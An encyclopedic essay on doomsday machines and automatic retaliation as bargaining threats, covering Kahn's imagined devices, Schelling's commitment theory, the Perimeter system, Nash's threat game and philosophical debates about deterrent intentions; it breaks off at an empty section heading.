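# Doomsday machines and automatic retaliation as bargaining threats

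## What it means to make failure to agree worse

A doomsday machine is an imagined device that automatically destroys all human life when a set condition is met. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought it up to test ideas about deterrence, and as far as public records show, nobody has ever built one. The same reasoning applies to smaller catastrophes. A party to a negotiation or standoff can arrange in advance for disaster to follow if the sides fail to agree, and can make the arrangement impossible for itself to cancel. If the other side believes this, it has more reason to accept terms it would otherwise refuse. The Soviet Union built a system with some of these features, called Perimeter, and researchers now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) would let states, or AI systems themselves, make such threats believable.

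Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units of something, and each can still get 40 by other means if talks fail. Neither will accept less than 40, so only the remaining 20 units are open to bargaining. If failure would instead leave both with 0, even a tiny share is better than no deal, and all 100 units are open. The no-agreement outcome is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Economists call it the disagreement point or threat point. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to that outcome.

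The political scientist James Fearon gave the example a military form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states are dividing $100, and either can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any whole-dollar split from 31–69 to 69–31 than with war. More generally, if state A wins a war with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs of fighting, as shares of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then a deal is acceptable to both if A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs.

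Making failure to agree worse widens the range of deals both sides would accept, up to a point. If war costs each state $50, fighting is worth nothing to either, and they could accept any division of the $100 prize. If it costs more, the prize is still $100, but the value of fighting falls below zero, and a frightened state might give up the entire prize plus something it already owned. A doomsday machine is the extreme case of making failure worse.

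A wider bargaining range does not guarantee a deal. Fearon argued that states can miss a bargain both prefer because each has reason to misstate its strength or resolve. They can also miss one because one state cannot trust the other to keep the terms. Powell (2006) found that this second problem can lead to war even when the range is not empty.

This leaves open what determines the no-agreement outcome. The mathematician John Nash at first took it as given. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he set its value at zero for both bargainers and considered only cases in which neither could affect the other's welfare without consent. That restriction excludes every device discussed here. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he dropped it and added threats, so that each party chooses what it will do if talks fail with the aim of getting better terms beforehand. *Modeling evidential cooperation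 in large worlds* (2023) uses "threat point" only for a fallback that players have chosen to improve their bargaining position, not for one that would have arisen anyway.

Nash's 1953 theory depends, awkwardly, on somebody carrying out the threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, noted that enforcement is much less of a problem when the same two parties face each other repeatedly than in Nash's one-off setting. In a single encounter, a party whose threat has failed must hurt itself with nothing left to gain. One proposed solution is a device that carries out the threat automatically.

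### Commitment and credible threats

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied most of the vocabulary for this problem. He used "commitment" to mean a step that removes or penalises one's own later choice to back down. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

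Schelling himself noticed that the seller can undo this trick by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A contract can therefore be cancelled if everyone involved can negotiate. Nobody can buy off a machine, which is part of its appeal as a commitment, but the people who maintain it may well accept payment.

Both sides can also bind themselves. Schelling pictured two bargainers who make binding final offers by post. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, and the offers are incompatible, there is no sale even though both wanted one. A commitment race is a contest to bind oneself first, so that the other side must adapt. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same danger for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, if their owners can bind them to positions in advance.

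A country does not need to commit itself to a threat it would want to carry out anyway, such as a threat to fight if invaded. Threats are harder to make if the threatener would not want to carry them out when the time came. For these, Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment or discretion, because the target will otherwise expect both sides to look for a way out once the threat has failed.

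A threat is credible if its target believes it is likely enough to be carried out. The target may believe a threat and still not give in, and the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, in *Out of the Loop* (2025), call a threat credible if the target expects the punishment to follow and effective if the target gives in. A state can also say that its response is automatic without making it so. In 1959, during a quarrel over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman, "Our rockets will fly automatically," but Harriman had no mechanism to inspect.

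Brinkmanship means raising a shared risk of disaster step by step until one side gives way. Schelling illustrated this with two climbers roped together, one of whom edges towards the drop. The threat can work even if his partner doesn't believe he would jump, as long as his partner believes he might slip.

### Preventing an act and forcing one

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an act, while compellence, a term Schelling coined, uses a threat to force one. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that the two differ in who has to move. To deter an advance, one side can rig a trip-wire that blows up both sides if the enemy crosses it, and then wait, preferably forever. The explosion can be far out of proportion to what the wire protects, because there is no explosion if the threat works.

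Compellence needs a deadline, which is hard to set because the target must have enough time to comply but not so much that it has no need to. The demand is usually vaguer than in deterrence, since "go back" doesn't specify how far, while "stop where you are" is clear. The target also needs some assurance that giving in will end the matter, because it may fear that yielding will bring further demands. Deterrent threats tend to provide this assurance themselves, because each day that passes without punishment confirms that the target will be left alone if it stays behind the line.

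According to Schelling, threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves works badly, because the target does not believe the threat until the bomb is in the air, and by then the damage is done. Adding a timer that can be stopped only by agreeing would make the threat believable. But the demand would still be vague, the target could still worry about further demands, and the timer would have to detect compliance.

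### Three devices that are easy to confuse

People use "making failure worse" for arrangements that put quite different pressures on the parties. In the table below, the first party builds the device, and before that each party gets 40 without a deal.

| Device | First party gets, if talks fail | Second party gets, if talks fail | First party's share in the deals still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
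| Rival-only: harms the second party | 40 | 0 | 40 to 100 |
| Mutual-harm: harms both unless they reach some deal | 0 | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| Demand-tied: harms both unless the first party gets at least 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 to 100 |

A device that harms only the rival widens the range of possible deals, and every deal it adds favours the builder. The threat is also easier to believe, because the builder does not suffer if it is carried out. In June 1945, after French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew. Truman risked very little by making this threat. According to Schelling, the French depended entirely on those supplies, and the message worked.

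A mutual-harm device gives its builder no such advantage. It adds as many bad deals for the builder as good ones, and signing any of them switches the device off, even one that leaves the builder with 5 units. If the builder is more frightened than the other side as the deadline approaches, it may do worse than if it had built nothing.

A demand-tied device combines a bad no-agreement outcome with a commitment to particular terms. The second party can take up to 10 units or get nothing, whereas without the device it could have walked away with 40. This is extortion, the form that the recent literature on AI bargaining mostly discusses. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives an example in which someone threatens to do Y unless an AI agent gives up an asset X. Y harms the agent's owners, and the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing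 it. Because the device is tied to specific terms, it also rules out an even split, which both parties would now accept. If the second party has meanwhile bound itself to take no less than 30, both end up with nothing.

Evidence about one of these devices does not carry over easily to another. For example, if a shared penalty gets two sides to sign some agreement by midnight, that is poor evidence that a device tied to a demand would get its builder 90.

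### Who gives the last order

Automatic retaliation needs no further human decision once the system is switched on. In semi-automatic retaliation, machines do the sensing, relaying and preparation, but a person still gives the final order. Popular accounts of Perimeter often fail to distinguish the two. Schwartz and Horowitz classify Perimeter as semi-autonomous because, by their description, it would have passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who could presumably have declined to launch.

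If that officer can refuse, the target may hope that he will, which makes the threat somewhat weaker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* infers that a commitment handed to an AI agent may be believable only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives the threatener a reason to take people out of the process. Doing so also removes anyone who might have caught a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that even a fully automatic system involves human choices, since someone has to design it, turn it on and, if it has an override, leave the override alone. A sceptical target will want to know whether the machine is really running and whether its owner has kept a hidden off switch.

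### Why most of the evidence is nuclear

Nuclear-armed states have spent decades trying to make others believe a threat that would probably ruin them if they carried it out. Their efforts have left doctrines, testimony and records of false alarms that no other field can match. There is much less evidence on automated nuclear threats. Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments partly because history offers so little data on automated systems in nuclear coercion, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the evidence on how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems as nascent at best.

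The nuclear record is an imperfect guide here because nuclear retaliation systems normally respond to an attack, while the device in question responds to the absence of a deal. This device would therefore be triggered even if nobody did anything.

A nuclear explosion is a physical event, so Perimeter's designers could look for it with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. A no-deal trigger would have to establish what people have consented to, and it would need some rule for handling a deal in principle, a request for another week, or a signature under protest. It could therefore go off because it missed an agreement, whereas an attack trigger's characteristic mistake is to register an attack that did not happen. The threatener would also have less reason to act. A country that has just suffered a nuclear strike may well want revenge, but when talks merely run out of time nobody has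 yet been hurt, and the threatener would be starting the catastrophe from a position it could have lived with. I therefore expect the no-deal threat to be harder to believe, at least while any person retains control over it.

A threat that waits for the other side to act, as a trip-wire does, can still serve aggression by protecting a conquest. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the Soviet system fundamentally defensive, but raises the case of Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening nuclear use if NATO intervenes. Threats that demand a concession outright have a poorer reputation. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose 2017 book Schwartz and Horowitz cite, judged nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence", while other scholars think brinkmanship can make such threats work.

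*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of Schelling's work on bargaining, argues that his theory reflects the assumptions of microeconomics and of a narrow American view of the Cold War, and that these assumptions led him to misdescribe Cuba and Vietnam, two cases he used to illustrate and justify the theory. This objection weakens his historical examples more than his definitions.

### What the evidence has to answer

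For any device of this kind, it matters whether the target believes the threat, whether the threat brings agreement, who gains from the agreement, and how often the device fires by mistake.

A target may believe a threat completely and still refuse, out of pride or because it has already committed itself to refusing. Even if the two parties reach a deal, it may leave the builder of the device worse off than before. The risk of a misfire matters even when the threat works. Schelling observed in 1956 that, as far as deterrence goes, no threat is too large if the target believes it, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. That reasoning applies only to a device that never misfires. Suppose a demand-tied device raises its builder's share from 50 units to 90, and a misfire would lose the builder 10,000. A one-in-250 chance of a misfire cancels the whole gain, and the larger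 the catastrophe, the smaller the chance needed to cancel it.

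## Kahn's doomsday machine and the arguments about credible threats

Ten years before Kahn published his idea, the physicist Leo Szilard described a weapon that could be used for it. In February 1950 Szilard joined three other scientists for a radio discussion of the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the text that April. A hydrogen bomb releases many neutrons, and Szilard pointed out that its makers could add an element that captures them and becomes radioactive. If the radioactive form lasted about five years, it would drift round the world and settle everywhere as dust. He calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be more than enough to kill everybody on earth. In a footnote to the printed text he gave cobalt as an example, and people have called the weapon the cobalt bomb ever since.

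Szilard thought the weapon mattered because a country could use it to make demands. Suppose the United States were about to win a ten-year war, and the Soviet Union announced that it would kill everybody unless the Americans stopped where they were. Szilard did not think the Americans could go on, which would make the losing side "invincible". The chemist Harrison Brown asked whether any nation would really rather kill everyone than accept defeat. Szilard said he didn't know, but that both countries might threaten to do it, and he asked who would risk not taking the threat seriously. His threat still depended on leaders who might lose their nerve at the last moment, while Kahn imagined a device that would give them no say.

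### Three imaginary machines

Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, before he published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. The passage on doomsday machines, which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes three devices, which Kahn matched to the kinds of act a country might want to deter. Type I deterrence prevents a direct attack on the United States, Type II severe aggression against others, and Type III minor provocations.

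Kahn's Doomsday Machine is meant for Type I deterrence. He imagined that $10 billion would buy a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Its owners protect it from attack, perhaps by putting it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If the sensors detect, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, the computer sets off the device.

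The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the threat to Types II and III. The United States would write a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union or China, listing everything that country must not do. It would then announce that a computer, well supplied with information about world affairs, would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The computer would have to classify political events, for example by deciding whether a shipment of arms to a rebel group amounts to aggression, which is far harder for a machine than counting explosions.

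In the Homicide Pact Machine, each side arranges to destroy the other automatically if it is attacked. Neither side cheats by buying forces that could destroy the other's weapons and save its own people. Kahn thought this somewhat more practical than the Doomsday Machine and better for neutral countries, which would not be part of the pact. Its main attraction for officials was that their own equipment would not kill them. Kahn thought the idea was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

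### How the Doomsday Machine scores

Kahn listed six desirable features of a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. Wohlstetter (2010) reproduces the list in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of highlights from Kahn's books. The table applies these criteria to the Doomsday Machine.

| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | High | It kills everyone, including whoever ordered the attack. |
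| Inexorable | High | An enemy cannot reach it, and nobody has to give an order. |
| Persuasive | High, if the enemy knows about it | The threat does not depend on anybody's nerve. |
| Cheap | Moderate | Kahn's $10 billion buys a complete deterrent, but it is a large sum. |
| Non-accident-prone | Doubtful | Rivals would be very careful, but the machine itself could malfunction. |
| Controllable | Very low | Once it fires, nobody can limit or stop the damage. |

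In a longer version of the passage, on Quotewise's quotation page *Herman Kahn*, Kahn credits the machine with minimising the probability of accidents or miscalculations. This is plausible for wars that governments blunder into, since a government that knew five explosions would end the world would guard its bombs closely. But that reasoning doesn't cover mistakes by the machine itself. Kahn called coding errors "an important technical consideration", but set them aside when he described the machine as the "ideal" Type I deterrent.

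The threshold of five explosions is also a compromise. It prevents a single stray bomb from ending the world, but an enemy that trusts the machine to count correctly could drop four without triggering it. Lowering the threshold to one would close that gap, but then any accidental nuclear explosion would set off the machine.

Kahn objected mainly to the lack of control. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Replacing the computer with human decision-makers would not have satisfied him, because he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world. He estimated that the machine would put one or two billion people at risk, ten times the possible casualties from ordinary nuclear forces, and thought that the United States or NATO would prefer a weaker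 deterrent whose failure would be less catastrophic.

Even a much smaller danger of accident put people off. Wohlstetter reports that when Kahn asked people to choose between an invulnerable system with a 1 per cent risk of accidental war and one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack, most chose the second.

### Two codes and a race

Kahn also expected the machine to provoke the attack or the rivalry it was supposed to prevent. He wrote that many people would consider building one the most provocative thing an opponent could do short of attacking, and that some would find it more provocative than an attack.

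Kahn's argument about the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine is an early description of a commitment race. As soon as the United States began building one, the Soviet Union would rush to build its own, and each would try to publish its code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the opponent to build a Doomsday Machine. If the American machine were running first, the Soviet Union could obey by giving up its project. But if both governments finished their machines before either learned of the other's, each machine would violate the other's code. A computer that enforced its code faithfully would then destroy the world as soon as it detected the other machine, before either government had a chance to give way.

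Kahn did not think the superpowers would get that far. He cited moral and political objections and officials' dislike of a device aimed at their own population, but his main reason was that both were status quo powers. The United States already had so much, and the Soviet Union had much and expected to gain a great deal more without running excessive risks, so both had little reason to risk everything on a machine.

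This argument depends on what a government stands to lose, so it is less reassuring about other governments. Kahn expected some countries to become rich and technically competent while remaining "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all", a phrase Wohlstetter quotes. He also considered whether a government could bargain by threatening to build a doomsday machine. He wrote that the West would not let the Soviet Union blackmail it into accommodation this way. But in the same discussion he said that most decision-makers would choose accommodation to the point of surrender, or a large risk of surprise attack, over buying such a machine themselves. A blackmailer who believed that might well expect some concessions.

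### Why people think Kahn recommended it

Kahn has a reputation for advocating the doomsday machine. Linda Hall Library's short biography *Herman Kahn* (2022) says he "proposed the idea of a Doomsday Machine", which is true only in the sense that he thought of it. Time's *Science* column complained that he discussed its political uses as calmly as if it were a bug killer.

Kahn was using the machine to test a theory he disliked. The editors who introduced his 1960 magazine article wrote that he mainly disputed the comforting idea that nuclear war was too horrible to happen. If a deterrent only had to be horrible and certain, the best one would be a machine that was sure to kill everybody. Almost nobody wants such a machine, so people must also care about what happens if deterrence fails. Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* makes the same point, reporting that Kahn called the machine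 ideal for anyone who really believed in massive retaliation, the policy of answering aggression with an overwhelming nuclear strike.

Kahn was surprised at how unanimously people rejected the doomsday machine. He had once been wary of mentioning the idea in case some colonel drew up an official requirement for it. But he noticed that more than a few scientists and engineers found it attractive, which he called disquieting. His manner contributed to people misunderstanding him. A 1965 review of one of his later books in The New York Review of Books said his loose vocabulary made him seem callous when he was probably only trying to be unemotional. By then he was dismissing the machine as impractical.

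### A risk instead of a certainty

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed a different way to make a ruinous threat believable, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener starts something that could end in disaster without anyone choosing it, such as a naval confrontation in which a captain might panic, and offers to stop when the other side gives way. It does not claim that it will choose disaster if the other side refuses.

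Invented numbers show why this can work for Schelling's two roped climbers, one of whom would never jump but might slip. Suppose the first climber gains 10 units by winning an argument, his partner loses 4 by giving in, and each loses 1,000 if they fall. Jumping would be absurd, but a one-in-200 chance of falling means an average loss of only 5 for each climber. The first climber can sensibly accept that risk if he thinks he will probably win, and his partner would do better to give in than to face it. A threatener can therefore make a risk of ruin small enough to be worth taking, which it can't do with certain ruin.

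The same method fails if the partner has more at stake than the first climber, because the partner will hold out longer. It also fails if the partner thinks the danger is fake. A climber who has secretly tied himself to a tree is bluffing just as much as one who threatens to jump, and a government that lets a crisis look dangerous while keeping it under control is doing much the same.

Kahn accepted part of this reasoning. In a passage Wohlstetter reproduces, he suggested that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage. In *On Escalation* (1965), he described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" and warned that war might very probably come from playing the game once too often. If each round carried a 1 in 200 chance of disaster, the chance of disaster over 100 rounds would be about 39 per cent.

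Kahn wanted a deterrent that was unlikely to go off by accident, whereas Schelling's threat depends on the possibility of an accident. If a government eliminated that possibility, it could only threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately.

### Intending what one should not do

Philosophers asked whether a rational person could make that deliberate decision, or even sincerely intend to make it. Imagine a country that would lose 100 units in a nuclear attack. If it retaliated, it would lose another 10, perhaps through fallout, and gain nothing. Sincerely intending to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from one in two to one in ten, which cuts the country's average loss from 50 units to 11. But after an attack, retaliating would only add 10 to its losses. An enemy that knows the country is rational can work this out, so it has no reason to fear retaliation.

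The philosopher David Gauthier argued in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) that retaliation could be rational. He held that if forming the intention to retaliate best serves an agent's ends, then acting on it is rational too, even though the same act would be irrational outside the context of deterrence. An agent known to reason this way can make a credible threat without a machine.

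David Lewis rejected this step in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He argued that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are two actions, and that a person can consistently approve of the first while condemning the second. Lewis also considered a defence of Gauthier. To form a real intention to retaliate, you might have to give yourself a desire to do so, and acting on that desire would then be rational. He replied that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, since the act would satisfy one implanted desire without serving your desires as a whole.

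Gauthier later changed his position. According to MacIntosh (2022), his 1984 theory was meant to support both keeping a promise to cooperate and carrying out a failed threat, while his 1994 theory supported only keeping the promise. There is good reason to separate the two, because someone who keeps a promise after the other side has cooperated is usually still better off than if they had made no promise, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if they had made no threat. Brams and Kilgour, who study conflict with game theory, objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees that the retaliator will carry out the threat. That would require something outside the retaliator's own reasoning, such as a machine.

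The moral version of the puzzle is older. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considered a country that can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. It cannot bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose it. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

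Kavka concluded that it would be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out. A deterrent intention affects other people before anyone acts, and if it succeeds, the threatened act never happens. An intention normally matters only through the act it leads to, which is why most people assume that intending to do wrong is itself wrong.

He also argued that a rational and morally good person could not form the intention. Such a person knows there are conclusive reasons against retaliating, and a rational intention has to fit the reasons one recognises. Making a pledge, however firmly, would not be enough. Kavka therefore concluded that it could be right for a good person to try to become worse, for instance through a re-education programme that left him preferring revenge to protecting innocent people.

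Kavka admitted that few real situations meet all his conditions, since bluffing generally has a reasonable chance of working. Lewis went further and called the nuclear case "completely bogus". After an attack, he argued, a president would not know how much of the country survived or how many enemy weapons remained unfired. A counterattack might be useless, or it might be the only way to save the country. Officers who intended to retaliate only if it might do some good would be frightening enough to deter an attack without intending pointless revenge. If Lewis is right, ordinary nuclear deterrence does not need a doomsday machine to be credible. His argument is less useful to someone who threatens catastrophe over a failed negotiation, because there may be no attack under way for the catastrophe to stop.

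### What a machine changes

Kavka mentioned that a defender could delegate retaliation to machines programmed to carry it out or to people known to want revenge. He treated the self-corrupted defender as a further example, since that person turns his future self into the avenger.

A machine avoids the puzzle by moving the choice to when it is built. In the example above, the country no longer has to intend an act that would lose it 10 units and gain it nothing. It only has to decide whether to build and switch on a device that cuts its average loss from 50 units to 11. Gauthier and Lewis disagreed about whether it would be rational to retaliate afterwards, but with a machine there is no later decision to make. A good person also doesn't have to come to want revenge. Whether the machine is worth building then depends on the odds and the stakes, including the chance of a malfunction.

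An off switch would undermine the threat's credibility, since a rational owner would use it after an attack. The target must also know that the machine exists. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has secretly switched on a doomsday machine and plans to announce it a few days later. An American general, unaware of the machine, sends his bombers before the announcement. Strangelove complains that keeping the machine secret defeats its purpose. A secret machine can still end the world, but it cannot deter anyone from triggering it. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept the real Perimeter system largely secret.

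Making the choice in advance, by building a machine that retaliates automatically, does not remove the moral problem. Kavka distinguished between deliberately risking killing and risking deliberate killing. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger deliberately risks killing, because he accepts that he might cause a fatal accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang risks deliberate killing, because he may turn into someone who kills on purpose. The builder of the machine avoids the youth's risk, since he will never have to choose to retaliate. But he is not much like the driver either, because he has designed the machine to kill innocent people if its condition is met.

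Kavka's defence of deterrent intentions also offers little support for Kahn's machine. It assumes that the threatened harm is at most roughly equal to the harm it prevents. Five nuclear explosions could kill millions, but the machine would respond by killing everyone, including people in countries that had nothing to do with the quarrel. Kahn saw this objection too. In a passage Wohlstetter quotes, he wrote that perhaps two-thirds of the world's inhabitants "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world".

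The machine would also remove the judgment that Lewis wanted a president to exercise. It could detect five explosions, but it could not take into account that a surrender might still save the survivors, or that the attack had been a mistake.

### Whether the arsenals are already a doomsday machine

Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst who had worked on American nuclear war plans, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the superpowers had already built such a machine. In the extract published by WTTW, the Chicago public broadcaster, he calls the American and Russian arsenals and war plans an existential danger to the human species. Part of his case is nuclear winter, the theory, not published until the 1980s, that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause crops to fail around the world. On Ellsberg's view, Kahn was wrong to think no government would build a doomsday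 machine, because both superpowers had done so unknowingly.

Ellsberg adds in *The Doomsday Machine Summary* that the basic elements of American readiness for nuclear war have hardly changed in almost sixty years. Thousands of weapons remain on hair-trigger alert, aimed mainly at Russian military targets, many of which are in or near cities. He also maintains that deterring a surprise attack was never the only or even the main purpose of American nuclear plans.

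Ellsberg's claim is about what the weapons could do, and scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Kahn's definition also requires that the machine act automatically. Today's arsenals are used only if someone orders it, and that person could refuse or order a smaller strike. Lewis, writing more than thirty years before Ellsberg's book, warned against inferring intentions from war plans. The American plans included "massive attack options", but he thought the planners' job was to provide too many options rather than too few, and hoped that nobody intended to use the worst of them.

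Ellsberg could fairly answer that this distinction may matter little in practice. Officers with only minutes to decide, working from prepared plans, might do little more than pass the order along, and it would make no difference to the people killed that someone had made a choice. The distinction still matters for bargaining, because the other side can doubt that anyone will give the order.

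## Bargaining models: when a worse no-agreement outcome pays

Even if the other side is sure that catastrophe will follow if talks fail, the threatener may not get better terms. Economists usually approach this problem through Nash's 1953 paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, in which the bargainers choose how bad failure will be before they divide anything.

### Nash's threat game

In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) describe the game in two stages. Each party first chooses a threat without knowing the other's choice, and the two threats determine the no-agreement outcome. The parties then settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over that outcome. Both know this rule from the start, so each chooses the threat that will get it the best final share.

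The rule is simplest when the parties can pass value to each other unit for unit, as they can with money. Economists call this transferable utility. Let *S* be the total to divide, and let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be what the parties get if talks fail. If party 1 receives *x*, the two gains are *x* − *d*<sub>1</sub> and *S* − *x* − *d*<sub>2</sub>. Their sum is the same whatever *x* is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

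*x* = (*S* + *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) / 2.

Each party therefore gets its no-agreement payoff plus half of what agreement adds. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, stress that only the difference between the two no-agreement payoffs matters, so each party tries to shift that difference in its own favour. The table shows four cases with a total of 100.

| Party 1 gets, if talks fail | Party 2 gets, if talks fail | Split under Nash's rule |
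|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50–50 |
| 0 | 0 | 50–50 |
| 10 | −30 | 70–30 |
| 0 | 20 | 40–60 |

A mutual-harm device that lowers both parties' no-agreement payoffs from 40 to 0 opens all 100 units to bargaining but does not change the split. The split would also stay the same if the device lowered both payoffs to −1,000. In the third case, the device lowers party 1's no-agreement payoff by 30 units and party 2's by 70, so party 1 gains half the difference, or 20 units. In the last case, party 1 has built a device that would hurt it more than party 2, and it loses 10 units because everyone believes the threat.

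Equal harm to both parties leaves the division unchanged because of how Nash modeled the final demands. Each party names a demand without knowing the other's, and both are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Asking for one more unit gains a unit if the demands are compatible, but it also makes failure a little more likely. That extra risk is the same whichever party asks, because it depends only on the sum of the demands. The parties therefore stop where both have the same amount to lose, which is 10 units each in the first case, 50 in the second and 60 in the third. A device that harms both equally gives both the same extra reason for caution, so neither concedes more to the other.

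A device tied to a demand does shift the split, even though it harms both sides equally, because it rules out an even split. If party 1 insists on at least 90, a 90–10 split has the largest product of the remaining deals (900, against 475 for 95–5), so party 1 gets 90.

Nash's rule also gives the threatener a smaller share when its threat would do it more damage. In a small game that Kohlberg and Neyman use, player 1 would ordinarily end up with 1 unit and player 2 with 5, but player 1 also has a move that leaves both with nothing. Under Nash's rule they share the 6 units equally, so player 2 in effect gives up 2 units to prevent that move. If the move would instead leave player 1 with a loss of 1 unit, player 1's share falls from 3 to 2.5. An older method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley built on the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives player 1 3.5 units in both versions.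 Shapley himself recognized as a defect that his method treats a threat that damages only the target the same as one that damages both sides.

Other theories besides Nash's give this result. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013) shows that all the major solutions for two-party games of this kind coincide if utility is transferable and both sides know all the payoffs.

The 50–50 result for equal harm depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. Suppose party 1 values each unit equally, while party 2 is risk-averse and values money by its square root, so that going from 0 to 25 units is worth as much to it as going from 25 to 100. With 40 units each if talks fail, Nash's rule gives party 1 about 50.3 units. With 0 each, it gives party 1 about 66.7. Party 1 gains because party 2 fears the same 40-unit loss more. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) uses a different model, in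 which each side chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the risk of breakdown, but the more risk-averse party still ends up with less. A mutual-harm device can therefore help a builder who is less risk-averse than its rival, but it hurts one who is more risk-averse.

### Why Nash needed an umpire

Nobody wants to carry out a threat that has failed. Nash dealt with this by assuming a kind of umpire who holds both parties to their threats and demands and enforces any bargain they reach. Without that assumption, the parties could ignore the threats made in the first stage of his game.

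Later theorists made the difficulty precise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, from which neither can gain by changing its own plan alone. In an example from Wikipedia's *Non-credible threat*, A tells B that he will set off a bomb and kill them both unless B hands over all his money. Suppose B has 100 units and each of them would lose 1,000 in the explosion. In one equilibrium, B pays and A plans to set off the bomb if B refuses. B would rather lose 100 than 1,000, and A loses nothing by his plan because B pays and A never has to carry it out.

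That equilibrium depends on a choice A would never make. If B did refuse, A would walk away, because setting off the bomb would lose him 1,000 and walking away would lose him nothing. B can work this out, so he keeps his money. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each party's plan remains its best choice at every point the game could reach, even points nobody expects it to reach. One finds such plans by backward induction, settling the last decision first and then working back to the beginning.

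The test removes most of the power of threats in Nash's theory. In the game with 6 units to share, player 1 would lose a unit by making its wrecking move, so player 2 ignores the threat and keeps its 5. Player 1 gets 1 unit if each later choice must be rational and 3 if an umpire enforces the threat. Kohlberg and Neyman think the higher figure is reasonable for a negotiation in which threats play a part, even unspoken ones. But a party can expect that much only if the other side has some reason to take the threat seriously.

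An automatic device with no off switch makes A's threat credible by removing A's last decision. B then chooses between losing 100 and losing 1,000, so he pays, and the plans are now subgame perfect.

Reputation can have some of the same effect. Abreu and Pearce suppose that each bargainer has a small chance of being someone who mechanically insists on fixed terms. A rational bargainer can gain by imitating such a person, and the two sides then try to outlast each other. As the chance of meeting a truly inflexible bargainer approaches zero, each side can still secure almost exactly the share that Nash predicted if it demands that share and carries out Nash's recommended threat while it waits.

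This works for a threat that a party can carry out month after month while talks continue, such as a punitive tariff. Schelling suggested a related method, which breaks a large threat into a series of small ones so that the threatener can use the first few to prove it will carry them out. Neither method suits a doomsday machine, whose owner cannot demonstrate it on a small scale and can use it only once.

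### Two sides that bind themselves

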